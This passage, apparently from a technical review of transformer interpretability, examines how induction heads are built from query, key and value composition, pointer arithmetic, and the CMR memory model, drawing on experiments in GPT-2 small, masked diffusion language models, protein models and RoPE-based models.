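Path patching could distinguish pointer arithmetic from the standard circuit. The experimenter would run a second sequence with A at position 6 instead of position 3, save what the duplicate-token heads write at position 9, and patch that output into the induction head's query on the original sequence. Attention should move from position 4 to position 7, whatever token is there, if the head uses pointer arithmetic, but stay at position 4 if it uses the standard circuit, because the labels in the keys haven't changed. This test would also rule out the kind of Q-composition that Goldowsky-Dill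 and colleagues found, in which an earlier head only passes on a copy of the current token.

The claim that an induction head reads the copied position and adds one rests on the brief report by Olsson and colleagues. The other findings above establish only that GPT-2 small has duplicate-token heads, that these heads write position information, and that the position vectors have a shape that suits the rotation.

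### A model of human memory with the same structure

Psychologists developed a similar mechanism to explain free recall, in which people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another that was near it in the list, more often one that came after it than before. The contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model explains both tendencies with a slowly changing context. Ji-An and colleagues rewrite this model as an induction circuit with Q-composition.

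CMR represents each word as a vector $f_i$ and keeps a context vector $t_i$ that mixes the old context with input from the latest word:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{IN}}$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the context change faster, and $\rho$ keeps the context vector's length at 1. During study, CMR stores each word together with the context just before it. One memory matrix maps words to contexts, and another maps contexts to words.

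Applied to the running example, CMR stores A with context $t_2$ and B with context $t_3$. In the simplest version, where the input from a new word is the word's own vector, the context after A is

$$t_3 = \rho\, t_2 + \beta f_A$$

When A comes up again, CMR retrieves the context stored with it, $t_2$, and combines it with $f_A$ in proportions set by a parameter $\gamma$:

$$t_9^{\text{IN}} = \gamma\, t_2 + (1-\gamma) f_A$$

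This mixture has the same two ingredients as $t_3$, the context stored with B, so CMR is most likely to recall B next.

| Pointer arithmetic | CMR |
|---|---|
| Token embedding | Word vector |
| Position vector | Context vector |
| Duplicate-token head finds the earlier A and copies its position | Word-to-context matrix retrieves the context stored with A |
| Query weights rotate "3" into "4" | Adding A's own vector moves $t_2$ towards $t_3$ |
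| Induction head attends to position 4 and copies B | Context-to-word matrix retrieves B |

The correspondence is close, but CMR's two retrieval steps are linear, with no softmax, and it has to compute each context from the one before, whereas a transformer has all its position vectors at once. CMR also gets the shift by one from the content of the word itself, while GPT-2 would need a learned rotation that is the same for every token. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that deeper transformers might build up a similar running context in the residual stream.

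In CMR, the match plotted against lag, the distance from the earlier A, peaks just after that A and falls off gradually, much like the scores for a blunt pointer in the first table. If we set $\beta = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ and ignore the context carried over from position 8, the match is about 0.71 for B at lag +1, 0.50 for A itself and for C, and 0.36 one step further out on each side.

### Similar curves from different circuits

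Ji-An and colleagues then looked for this curve in trained models. They gave each model a random sequence of 100 common tokens twice in a row and averaged every head's attention scores by lag from −5 to +5. They then measured how far these averages were from the best-fitting CMR curve, which they call the CMR distance. Across 12 models, the heads that scored highest on induction had average distances between 0.05 and 0.12. A bell curve with the same number of parameters fit much worse, at 0.97 to 1.0.

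The bell curve may be a weak comparison. The distance formula divides by the variance of the attention scores, and if this is the variance across lags, a flat line would already have a distance of about 1. A narrow bell curve centred on lag +1 should fit an induction head better than a flat line does.

A head's fit to CMR describes what the head attends to, not the mechanism that produces that attention. In GPT-2 small, a duplicate-token head whose attention peaks at lag 0 also fits CMR well, though it isn't an induction head. So a small CMR distance doesn't reliably identify induction, let alone the circuit that implements it.

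The standard circuit can produce such curves too. Suppose the earlier head attends 60% to the previous token, 25% to the one two back and 15% to the one three back. It writes a strong copy of A at position 4 and weaker copies at positions 5 and 6. An induction head that matches A against these copies will attend most to lag +1, less to +2 and even less to +3. Heads that attend to several previous tokens are common enough that one appears in the corrected two-layer diagram.

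The choice of models supports the same conclusion. The 12 models were GPT-2 small, eight sizes of Pythia, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, and all except GPT-2 small use RoPE. RoPE rotates queries and keys according to their positions, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) explains for a closely related model. It adds no position vector to the residual stream, so a duplicate-token head has no ready-made pointer to copy. A model could in principle rebuild one. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) cites a theorem that a single transformer block can recover absolute positions without any positional encoding if the sequence begins with a special start token. But nothing in the attention curves indicates that these models do so, and the curves for the RoPE models look like those for GPT-2 small, which has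 ready-made pointers.

Ji-An and colleagues also removed the 10% of heads with the smallest CMR distances and tested the models on ordinary web text. In most models, this reduced the advantage in predicting later tokens over earlier ones more than removing the same number of random heads did. This is evidence that the heads matter for using context. The researchers caution that it can't confirm a role for the memory-like pattern, since the heads may matter for other reasons, and that it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger transformers.

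In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of lag analysis to GPT-2 models they trained from scratch. In the models trained on Wikipedia text, attention in the induction heads fell off gradually after the peak at lag +1, but not in the other direction. The decline usually had a time constant of 2 to 4 tokens, which is steep compared with human memory, where contiguity extends over much longer ranges.

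The one-sided shape is more like what the standard circuit would produce with a previous-token head that attends several tokens back. A blunt pointer with one frequency would give scores that fall off equally on both sides of position 4, so the earlier A would score almost as highly as B. This is only a hint, because a pointer with several frequencies could have a different profile.

Mistry and colleagues also varied the strength of the position vectors by training five versions of GPT-2 small in which they multiplied the vectors by a fixed factor before adding them to the token embeddings. The induction score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token.

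| Factor | Average induction score | Number of induction heads | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.0006 | 25 | 19.8 |
| 1 | 0.0024 | 20 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.0038 | 15 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 0.0055 | 13 | 19.8 |

At factors of 0.5 and above, stronger position vectors went with higher average scores in fewer heads, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, hardly changed. Mistry and colleagues consider this consistent with induction heads relying on the similarity between neighbouring position vectors. Pointer arithmetic would depend on position vectors in this way, but so would the standard circuit, because its previous-token head needs them to find the previous position.

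The scores are also very low. A head that spread its attention evenly over the 500 tokens of the first copy would score 0.002, so the average head counted here was barely doing induction. GPT-2 small trained on a sample of 10 billion tokens of web text reached an average of 0.05, so it would be a better subject for the same experiment.

Removing the heads with scores above 0.01, about 5% of the total, eliminated the models' tendency to continue with the token that had followed the current one earlier. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect. This links the memory-like behaviour to induction heads, but it doesn't show which circuit the models use, because both circuits end in an induction head and removing that head disables either circuit.

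## Queries that carry a neighbouring token: masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion language models can't do induction without Q-composition. These models generate text by replacing a row of mask symbols with tokens over several steps. They have no causal mask, so every position can attend to both sides, and they predict each missing token at its own position.

Suppose the running example continues with a mask symbol at position 10 and C at position 11, and the model has to fill in B. An autoregressive model, which predicts from left to right, would make this prediction at position 9, where it can build a query from the embedding of A. The diffusion model makes it at position 10, where the only token embedding is the mask symbol's. A query built from that embedding would be the same whichever token came before the mask. An earlier head therefore has to copy information about the neighbouring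 tokens into position 10 before a later head can look for a match.

### Both sides of the match are shifted

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi trace how small diffusion models do this:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer writes the left neighbour at every position. It writes A at position 10 and also at position 4.
2. A next-token head in the same layer writes the right neighbour, which is C at both positions.
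3. An induction head in the second layer builds its query at position 10 from these records and compares it with keys built from the same kind of record. Position 4 matches.
4. The head's OV circuit copies B to position 10 and raises its logit.

| Position | Token | Left neighbour | Right neighbour | Match with the gap at position 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | other | B | no |
| 4 | B | A | C | both sides |
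| 5 | C | B | other | no |
| 9 | A | other | mask | no |
| 10 | mask | A | C | both sides (itself) |
| 11 | C | mask | other | no |

The earlier four-term expansion, with $e$ for embeddings and $h$ for what the first layer added, shows why the keys also need an earlier head's output. With the query at position 10, the two terms with $e_{10}$ don't depend on what surrounds the gap. The term with $h_{10}$ and $e_j$ is Q-composition alone. It compares the gap's left neighbour with the token at each position, so it points to the As at positions 3 and 9. Attending to position 3 would be enough only if another head had already copied B there, which bidirectional attention allows. The term with $h_{10}$ and $h_j$ compares the gap's left neighbour with the left neighbour of each position, so it points to B.

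In the standard induction circuit, only the keys carry the token from the previous position. In masked diffusion models, the queries do too, so the query at the masked position matches the key at B directly.

The gap also matches itself, and attending there would retrieve only the mask symbol. The head could avoid this by using the term with $e_{10}$ and $e_j$ to give a low score to any key that contains the mask embedding.

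### Training and induction scores

Catruna and Radoi trained autoregressive and diffusion models on text from educational web pages. The models had one, two or three attention layers, with 16 heads per layer and no MLPs. The two kinds of model differed only in the training objective and the attention mask. They trained each combination of kind and depth with three random seeds.

Each test sequence was 256 random tokens followed by a copy of them. The gaps were in the second copy in the forward test and in the first copy in the reverse test, with the answers in the other copy. The induction score is the increase in the log probability of the correct token compared with a sequence that has the same gaps but no repetition. It is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

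One-layer models scored near zero. Two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 nats forward and 4.07 in reverse, so repetition made the correct token about 60 times as likely on average. It makes sense that the two scores are close, because the circuit doesn't depend on which copy comes first. The reverse test can't be applied to autoregressive models.

To find out how much each side contributes, Catruna and Radoi varied which of the four nearest tokens on each side remained visible, while keeping the number of mask symbols constant and the source copy intact. With only the left neighbours visible, the two-layer diffusion models scored 2.23, compared with 3.46 for the autoregressive models. With both sides visible, the diffusion models scored 4.39. They conclude that the diffusion models' advantage comes from seeing both sides, and that their one-sided mechanism is no stronger than that of the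 autoregressive models.

The gap between 2.23 and 3.46 may be partly because the diffusion models learned from fewer predictions. An autoregressive model learns from its prediction of every token, while the diffusion models learned only from masked tokens, which were a little over a third of the total under their masking schedule. The diffusion models were also worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity at two layers of at most 117.5, against 64.5 for the autoregressive models.

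The score of 4.39 is close to the sum of the scores for the two sides separately. A likely explanation is that some induction heads mainly match left neighbours, others mainly match right neighbours, and both groups add to the logit of B. It is less likely that the second neighbour helps by providing extra information. With 256 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of about 50,000, A almost never occurs twice in the source copy, so one neighbour is already enough to identify the right place.

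### Removing heads and setting the two sides against each other

Ablations support this division. The researchers replaced one head's output at a time with its average over sequences without repetition. In each model, one previous-token head and one next-token head in the first layer stood out. The table gives the range over three models at each depth.

| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
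| Forward score before ablation (nats) | 3.54–3.88 | 4.51–4.73 |
| Drop without the previous-token head | 2.07–2.47 | 3.00–3.30 |
| Drop without the next-token head | 1.62–2.11 | 2.16–3.30 |
| Number of induction heads | 4 | 4–5 |
| Their attention from the gap to the answer | 0.25–0.56 | 0.44–0.70 |

The two drops sometimes add up to more than the whole score, because both ablations disrupt the same later copying step. The induction heads were easy to identify, since the next-highest head put only about 0.03 of its attention on the answer. Three-layer models had some weaker induction-like heads in their last layer, but the path from the first layer to the second remained dominant.

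Catruna and Radoi tested whether either neighbour can direct the copying by itself, which ablation alone doesn't show. They wrote prompts with two conflicting sources. One source shared only the gap's left neighbour and contained one answer, while the other shared only the right neighbour and contained a different answer. The models gave the two answers similar probabilities, with a difference in log probability between −0.01 and +0.32. When both sources supported the first answer, the difference was 2.1 to 2.8. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer supported by the right neighbour, and removing the next-token head shifted it the other way. These opposite shifts are good causal evidence for two partly separate routes.

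### Splitting an attention logit into query and key parts

The researchers wanted to find out whether the neighbour heads' output enters the induction head through the query, the key or both. They split the attention logit (the score before the softmax) from the gap to the answer according to where each part came from.

The vector that a second-layer head reads is a sum of the token embedding, the positional embedding and the outputs of the 16 first-layer heads. If $x_i^{(a)}$ is component $a$ at position $i$, the logit is

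$$s_{10,4} = \sum_a \sum_b \big(x_{10}^{(a)}\big)^\top W_{QK}\; x_4^{(b)}$$

The result is a grid with query components along one side and key components along the other. With 18 components on each side, it has 324 entries that add up to the full logit. K-composition alone would give a large entry where the token embedding supplies the query and an earlier head supplies the key. If the query carried a position, the large entry would be where an earlier head supplies the query and the positional embedding supplies the key.

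The split works only if the components add, which normalisation prevents by dividing each vector by a number that depends on all of its components. Catruna and Radoi replaced that number with a constant, absorbed it into the weights and briefly trained the models to recover performance. At two layers, perplexity barely changed (117.2 against 117.5), but the forward score fell from 4.13 to 3.67. They also used these modified models for the ablations and conflict prompts.

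For every induction head, the largest entry was where the same first-layer pathway supplied both the query and the key. That pathway was the previous-token head for heads that matched left neighbours and the next-token head for heads that matched right neighbours. These entries ranged from 2.7 to 8.3, while all others were below 2.4. This is direct evidence of combined Q- and K-composition, and much stronger than a composition score, because it measures what contributed to the attention on actual inputs.

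However, the largest entry doesn't always account for the attention on its own. The answer receives at least a quarter of the attention in each of these heads. If the other 511 positions had equal scores, a quarter would require the answer's score to be about 5.1 higher than theirs. An entry of 2.7 is well short of that, so smaller entries must also contribute in some heads.

Some of that contribution probably comes from tokens two positions away. Weaker first-layer heads attend to these tokens, and removing one of those heads lowered the score by 0.4 to 0.7 nats. In another test, only a short stretch around the gap matched the source. The score was 0.03 with no matching neighbours, 2.28 with one on each side and 4.29 with two on each side, and longer stretches added almost nothing. Catruna and Radoi attribute the increase to sharper attention.

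The same dependence on nearby tokens appears when most of the sequence is masked. The two-layer models still scored 4.71 with 90% of the tokens masked when the two neighbours on each side were left unmasked. When the nearby tokens were masked instead, the score fell to about 0.5.

The OV circuit copies tokens, as expected. In one induction head the researchers examined, attending to a token tended to raise that token's logit. Over the full vocabulary, the copied token ranked first for about one in five tokens, so this head would often determine the prediction only in combination with other heads.

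At a gap, the first layer also adds information about how much of the whole sequence is masked. A linear probe could recover the share of masked tokens from a single position after the first layer ($R^2$ of 0.82 to 0.91), but not before it. Changing this signal at a gap made the models less certain of their predictions, which suggests that they use it to estimate how far the text is from complete.

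An autoregressive head can use the same combination of Q- and K-composition to match more than one preceding token. If X comes before both As, the query at position 9 can combine A with a copy of X from position 8, while the key at position 4 combines copies of A from position 3 and X from position 2. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can represent this kind of matching for any fixed number of tokens, but it doesn't show that language models learn it.

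### Larger models

Catruna and Radoi's models have at most three layers and no MLPs, and the task uses random tokens. The argument about the mask symbol doesn't depend on model size, so any model that predicts at the gap itself needs some form of Q-composition. The circuit could still differ in a larger model. It could also differ in diffusion models that corrupt text with random tokens instead of mask symbols, because there the position to predict contains an ordinary token.

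The closest test in larger models involves proteins. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied two models that fill in masked amino acids, ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESM-C (600 million). Both were at least 99% accurate when the missing amino acid was part of an exact repeat. Of the 149 attention heads that mattered consistently in ESM-3, 99 attended mostly to positions at a fixed distance, and only a handful were induction heads, which attended from the masked position to the corresponding amino acid in the other copy of the repeat.

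This is the same arrangement on a larger scale, but one neighbour would not reliably identify the matching position. There are only 20 common amino acids, so about ten positions in a random sequence of 200 would have the same left neighbour as the gap. The models also reached about 79% accuracy on inexact repeats where an amino acid next to the gap had changed, so they must use a wider context.

Pomerants and colleagues also estimated how strongly each group of components influenced the others. In ESM-3, the fixed-distance heads influenced MLPs more than they directly influenced induction heads, and the MLPs influenced the induction heads. Some of the context therefore probably passes through MLPs before reaching the induction heads. The estimates don't separate queries from keys, so they don't show whether the same kind of record enters both.

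For large diffusion language models such as LLaDA and Dream, the evidence is more indirect. In *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, that attend to the relevant passage while the model produces an answer. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the heads that attend furthest away hurts performance more than removing the most local ones, especially when the evidence is far from the gap. Induction heads would fit both descriptions, but so would other heads that retrieve information. Neither experiment tests what determines where the heads attend.

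Some large diffusion models also start out as autoregressive ones. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two such models, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, with the models they came from. Accuracy on the name-completion task fell to 28.1% when they removed the important connections that a diffusion model shared with its original, but was 92.4% when they removed the same number of unshared ones. They didn't test induction, but the result makes it plausible that a converted model would keep parts of the original model's induction circuit. If it still predicted the token at position 10 from position 9, the A at position 9 could supply the query as before, and the standard circuit could keep working without Q-composition.

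## What value composition can and cannot do

V-composition changes what a later head copies but not where it attends, so it can't produce induction on its own in a model with a causal mask. It can still be part of an induction circuit, and it can carry an induction head's output to other heads, as it does in GPT-2 small during the name-completion task.

### Two heads that act as one

Suppose head $h_1$ is in an earlier layer than head $h_2$. At position $k$, the first head writes

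$$W_{OV}^{h_1} \sum_j A^{h_1}_{kj}\, x_j$$

The second head collects this output from every position $k$ that it attends to and applies its own OV matrix. The result at position $i$ is

$$\sum_k A^{h_2}_{ik}\, W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \sum_j A^{h_1}_{kj}\, x_j \;=\; W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \sum_j \big(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big)_{ij}\, x_j$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the output of a single head with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Each row of the combined pattern still adds up to 1, and the pattern is still causally masked. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the pair as one unit, called a virtual attention head. No such formula exists for Q- and K-composition, because the earlier head's output passes through the later head's softmax.

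Two previous-token heads joined by V-composition form a virtual head that attends two positions back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already do this. A head that finds the subject of a clause and a head that finds the previous clause could likewise combine to find the subject of the previous clause.

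The number of possible pairs of heads grows quickly with depth. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues think virtual heads may suit tasks that move little information, such as passing on whether the text is in the past tense, because a full head is larger than such a task needs.

### Position 3 never contains B

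To predict B in the running example, a virtual head must move information from position 4 to position 9. Its weight between those positions is

$$\big(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big)_{9,4} = \sum_{k=4}^{9} A^{h_2}_{9k}\, A^{h_1}_{k4}$$

The sum starts at 4 because positions 1 to 3 come before B and can't attend to it. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) states this as a general property of virtual heads under a causal mask. The later head can easily find position 3, where the token is also A. But anything the earlier head wrote there came from positions 1 to 3, so copying it can't return B.

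In each of the remaining terms, one of the heads still has to find B or a copy of it. If $k$ is 4, the earlier head attends from B to itself, and the later head has to find position 4. If $k$ is between 5 and 8, the earlier head copies B forward, and the later head has to find the copy. If $k$ is 9, the earlier head has to find position 4 directly.

Without Q- or K-composition, each attention score depends only on the original tokens and positions at its two ends, so neither head's scores single out the right position, just as in a one-layer model. The A at position 3 affects the other attention weights only through the softmax, which scales them all by the same factor. More layers of V-composition don't help, because every path from position 4 to position 9 stays within positions 4 to 9.

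A model can avoid the problem if the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated token never changes. Xu and colleagues give the example of training on sequences of the form A B A, where copying the previous token is enough, although this fails on A B C A.

### A circuit that copies B twice

V-composition can contribute if K-composition directs the later head. The following circuit attends to position 5, where the token is C, and still predicts B:

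1. A first-layer head that attends two positions back copies A from position 3 to position 5. It writes A in directions that the induction head's keys read.
2. A previous-token head in the same layer copies B from position 4 to position 5, in directions that the induction head's values read.
3. At position 9, the induction head's query for A matches the key at position 5.
4. The induction head's OV circuit reads the copy of B, ignores C, and raises the logit of B.

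The circuit needs three heads, one more than the textbook circuit. Position 5 also has to store three tokens (C and the copies of A and B), whereas position 4 in the textbook circuit stores two. And B passes through two OV circuits, so any loss in the first copy carries over to the second.

One first-layer head can't do both copying jobs by dividing its attention between the last two tokens. It has only one OV matrix, so it would write A and B in the same directions, and their order would be lost. Two previous-token heads in successive layers could move the information two positions, but then the induction head would have to be in the third layer, whereas the textbook circuit could already predict B in the second.

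In all of these cases, the key contains a token copied forward by $m$ positions and the value contains one copied forward by $n$, so the later head attends to position $3+m$ and retrieves the token from position $3+m-n$. Induction requires $m-n=1$.

| Key copied forward by | Value copied forward by | Position attended to | Token retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | B (textbook circuit) |
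| 2 | 1 | 5 | B (circuit above) |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | the token before A |
| 0 | −1 | 3 | B (impossible with a causal mask) |

The three-head circuit is a construction, and none of the studies discussed so far found it in a trained model. The usual tests would miss it, though, which weakens this evidence against it. Olsson and colleagues require an induction head to attend to the earlier B, but the induction head in this circuit attends to the token after B. Many models have previous-token heads, and some have heads that attend further back, so a model could add this circuit to the textbook one with few changes. An attention layer that shifts keys or values by design wouldn't need the extra heads.

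Trained induction circuits do use V-composition in a less interesting way. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the second-layer head takes its keys from a first-layer head, but its values can come from the original embedding or from other first-layer heads. In the web-text model of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the values come partly from heads that copy B at its own position, the $k=4$ term in the sum above. This changes the form in which the induction head reads B, but the shift from A to B still comes from the keys.

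### Bidirectional models and the reverse task

Without a causal mask, V-composition alone can implement induction. Suppose A appears at positions 3 and 9, and B is at position 4. A next-token head copies B from position 4 to position 3. At position 9, a later duplicate-token head matches A with the earlier A, attends to position 3 and copies B from the first head's output. This second head has to attend less to its own position, because the next-token head has copied whatever is at position 10 there. Masked diffusion models can't use this circuit unchanged, because they predict at the mask symbol.

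A causal model can use the same plain match to retrieve the token before a match. In the path-finding model that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, the input lists the edges of a tree as pairs of tokens, a source A followed by a target B. To climb the tree from B, the model has to retrieve A, which the causal mask allows because A comes before B. The first layer copies A to B's position. A later head, which they call a deduction head, finds B and copies the A stored there. Each further layer can repeat this from the node just found, so the six-layer model can climb up to five edges.

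Linear probes show the effect of the mask. Brinkmann and colleagues trained these simple classifiers to recover a whole edge from the residual stream at a single position, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it at the target's position, but only from 0.13 to 0.19 at the source's position, because the source comes first and can't attend to the target.

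In an appendix, Brinkmann and colleagues write that transformers can learn induction heads through either K-composition or V-composition, citing Elhage and colleagues. But Elhage and colleagues don't claim this. The only alternative to K-composition they mention is pointer arithmetic. Olsson and colleagues name K- and Q-composition as the two mechanisms, as do Ji-An and colleagues.

Brinkmann and colleagues also classify their deduction heads as K-composition, which doesn't fit their description. The key at B's position only needs B's own embedding, and the copied A enters through the value. In the convention they adopt from Elhage and colleagues, their formula for the second layer's attention scores has the first head's output on the query side and a plain token embedding on the key side. That makes sense because the first layer also copies the goal node to the final position, where the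 search starts. The second-layer head therefore seems to combine Q-composition, which supplies the node to look for, with V-composition, which supplies the answer.

### The frozen-attention test

Elhage and colleagues found no pair of heads with significant V-composition in their two-layer model. But a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 possible virtual heads, and many small contributions could add up. They tested this by running the model several times:

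1. Run the model normally and save every head's attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. The prediction now depends only on the current token's embedding. Record the loss.
3. Run it with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in step 2 and saving the new ones. Every head now contributes, but only what it copies directly from the embeddings. Record the loss.
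4. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in step 3. The second-layer heads now also contribute what they copy from the first layer's output. Record the loss.

The difference in loss between steps 3 and 4 is the marginal effect of all the virtual heads together. Forcing the attention patterns preserves the effects of Q- and K-composition, so the test removes only V-composition.

In the running example, the textbook circuit would predict B by step 3, because the induction head still attends to position 4, which holds B's original embedding. With the three-head circuit above, the induction head in step 3 would attend to position 5, where there would be no copy of B. B would appear only in step 4. Running the test on repeated random tokens could therefore distinguish the two circuits.

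The virtual heads had a small marginal effect on the loss. Elhage and colleagues concluded that studying the individual heads, especially those in the second layer, is better in two-layer attention-only models. They cautioned that virtual heads may matter more in other models, particularly larger ones.

The test is also biased against virtual heads. It adds them last, so it measures only the improvement they make beyond what the individual heads have already achieved. If a model had both the textbook circuit and the three-head circuit, the textbook circuit would already have predicted B by step 3, and the three-head circuit would seem to contribute little.

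### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-documented case of V-composition involving induction heads comes from a name-completion task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to the correct name than to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, whose main path is as follows.

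| Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Output enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | values of the inhibition heads |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | values of the inhibition heads |
| Inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | queries of the name movers |
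| Name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | the logits |

An induction head and an inhibition head form a virtual head that connects the final "to" with "went". In ordinary induction, an induction head at the second "John" would raise the probability of "went" as the next word. Here the inhibition heads use the induction head's output to stop the name movers from attending to "John".

Wang and colleagues established the connection with path patching. They replaced what each head at the second "John" sends to the inhibition heads with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. Two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads had a significant effect through the values. The values were the most important of the inhibition heads' three inputs, and the queries had no significant direct effect.

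They then tested what these four heads pass on. Patching in outputs from sentences with different position information reduced performance by at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the drop was less than 8% as large as the one from patching the inhibition heads. So the four heads mostly pass on where the earlier "John" was, and very little about which name it is.

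Wang and colleagues didn't investigate how an induction head encodes this position. A head that attends to "went" could copy that token's position vector along with the token itself. They also didn't check whether the OV circuits of the duplicate-token heads copy position vectors, which would have been useful evidence about the first half of pointer arithmetic.

The induction heads themselves fit the textbook account. Patching the keys at "went" identified two previous-token heads that the induction heads depend on. This is better evidence for K-composition in GPT-2 small than an ablation would be, because the patching isolates the keys. However, the experiment covers only two induction heads on one task and doesn't rule out another contribution through their queries.

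The circuit alone recovers 87% of the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in logits, but it is incomplete. A targeted search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 logits, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, backup heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

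*Talking Heads* used the weights to examine how one duplicate-token head connects to the inhibition heads. Heads known to interact didn't reliably have higher ordinary composition scores than random heads, so the paper split each head's matrix into components that each write in a single direction, and scored the components separately. Two of the duplicate-token head's 64 components composed with the inhibition heads far more than the rest. At the position of either name, adding vectors from the plane spanned by these two components changed which name the model avoided, but the same intervention with random heads or other components did not.

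Two dimensions are enough to mark a name as repeated, the kind of small task Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to be useful for. Induction through the values would have to carry the identity of B, which could be any of about 50,000 tokens, and two dimensions would hardly be enough to distinguish them. The previous-token head in the three-head circuit would need many more of its 64 dimensions to copy B, and the induction head would have to read them all.

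## How the positional encoding limits the choice of circuit

Pointer arithmetic needs a position vector that a head can copy, and the standard circuit needs a head that can find the previous position. The positional encoding determines how easily a model gets either. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, while the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues adds them only to the inputs of queries and keys. Most recent open models use RoPE, and a few experimental models have no positional encoding.

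| Encoding | A first-layer attention score depends on | First-layer values contain | Layers for the standard circuit | Layers for pointer arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, in the residual stream | both tokens and both positions | token and position | 2 | 2 |
| Added only to queries and keys | both tokens and both positions | token | 2 | 3 |
| RoPE | both tokens and the distance between them | token | 2 | 3 |
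| None | both tokens | token | 3 | 3 |

The layer counts are for simple constructions and are not proven minimums. Wherever the table lists 3 layers, the first layer has to rebuild position information from the causal mask.

### How RoPE produces a previous-token head

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair as a vector in a plane. At position $i$, it rotates pair $\ell$ by the angle $i\theta_\ell$, where $\theta_\ell$ is that pair's frequency. In the classic version, the frequencies range from about 1 radian per position down to about 0.0001.

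The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a query arrow at position $i$ starts at angle $\alpha$ and a key arrow at position $j$ starts at angle $\beta$. After the rotation they are at $\alpha + i\theta$ and $\beta + j\theta$, so the angle between them is $(\alpha-\beta) + (i-j)\theta$. The two positions matter only through the distance $d = i-j$. Adding up all the pairs gives

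$$s(d) = \sum_\ell A_\ell \cos(\theta_\ell d + \varphi_\ell)$$

where $A_\ell$ is the product of the two lengths and $\varphi_\ell = \alpha_\ell - \beta_\ell$ is the angle between the arrows before rotation.

In general $A_\ell$ and $\varphi_\ell$ depend on the two tokens. But if a head's queries are nearly the same for every token, and its keys are too, they become constants and the score depends only on distance. The head can then learn the phases $\varphi_\ell = -\theta_\ell$, which give

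$$s(d) = \sum_\ell A_\ell \cos\big(\theta_\ell (d-1)\big)$$

Every cosine equals 1 at $d = 1$, so the head attends to the previous token. The same phases work at every position.

One frequency isn't enough, for the same reason as in pointer arithmetic. At 1 radian per position, the rotation nearly completes a full turn in six steps, so the score at $d = 7$ is $\cos 6 \approx 0.96$. The table shows the scores from position 9, first with this frequency alone and then averaged over four frequencies (1, 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42 radians).

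| Distance | Position | One frequency | Four frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 6 | −0.42 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.99 | −0.36 |
| 5 | 4 | −0.65 | −0.60 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.28 | −0.50 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.96 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.10 |

The slower frequencies break the near-tie at position 2, but they also bring the immediate neighbours' scores closer to the peak. To give position 8 ten times the attention of either neighbour, the head would have to multiply the four-frequency scores by about 9.5, compared with 5 for the single frequency. The four frequencies also nearly tie at $d = 403$, where the score is 0.99, but adding a much slower frequency would break that near-tie. A typical head of 128 dimensions has 64 frequencies available.

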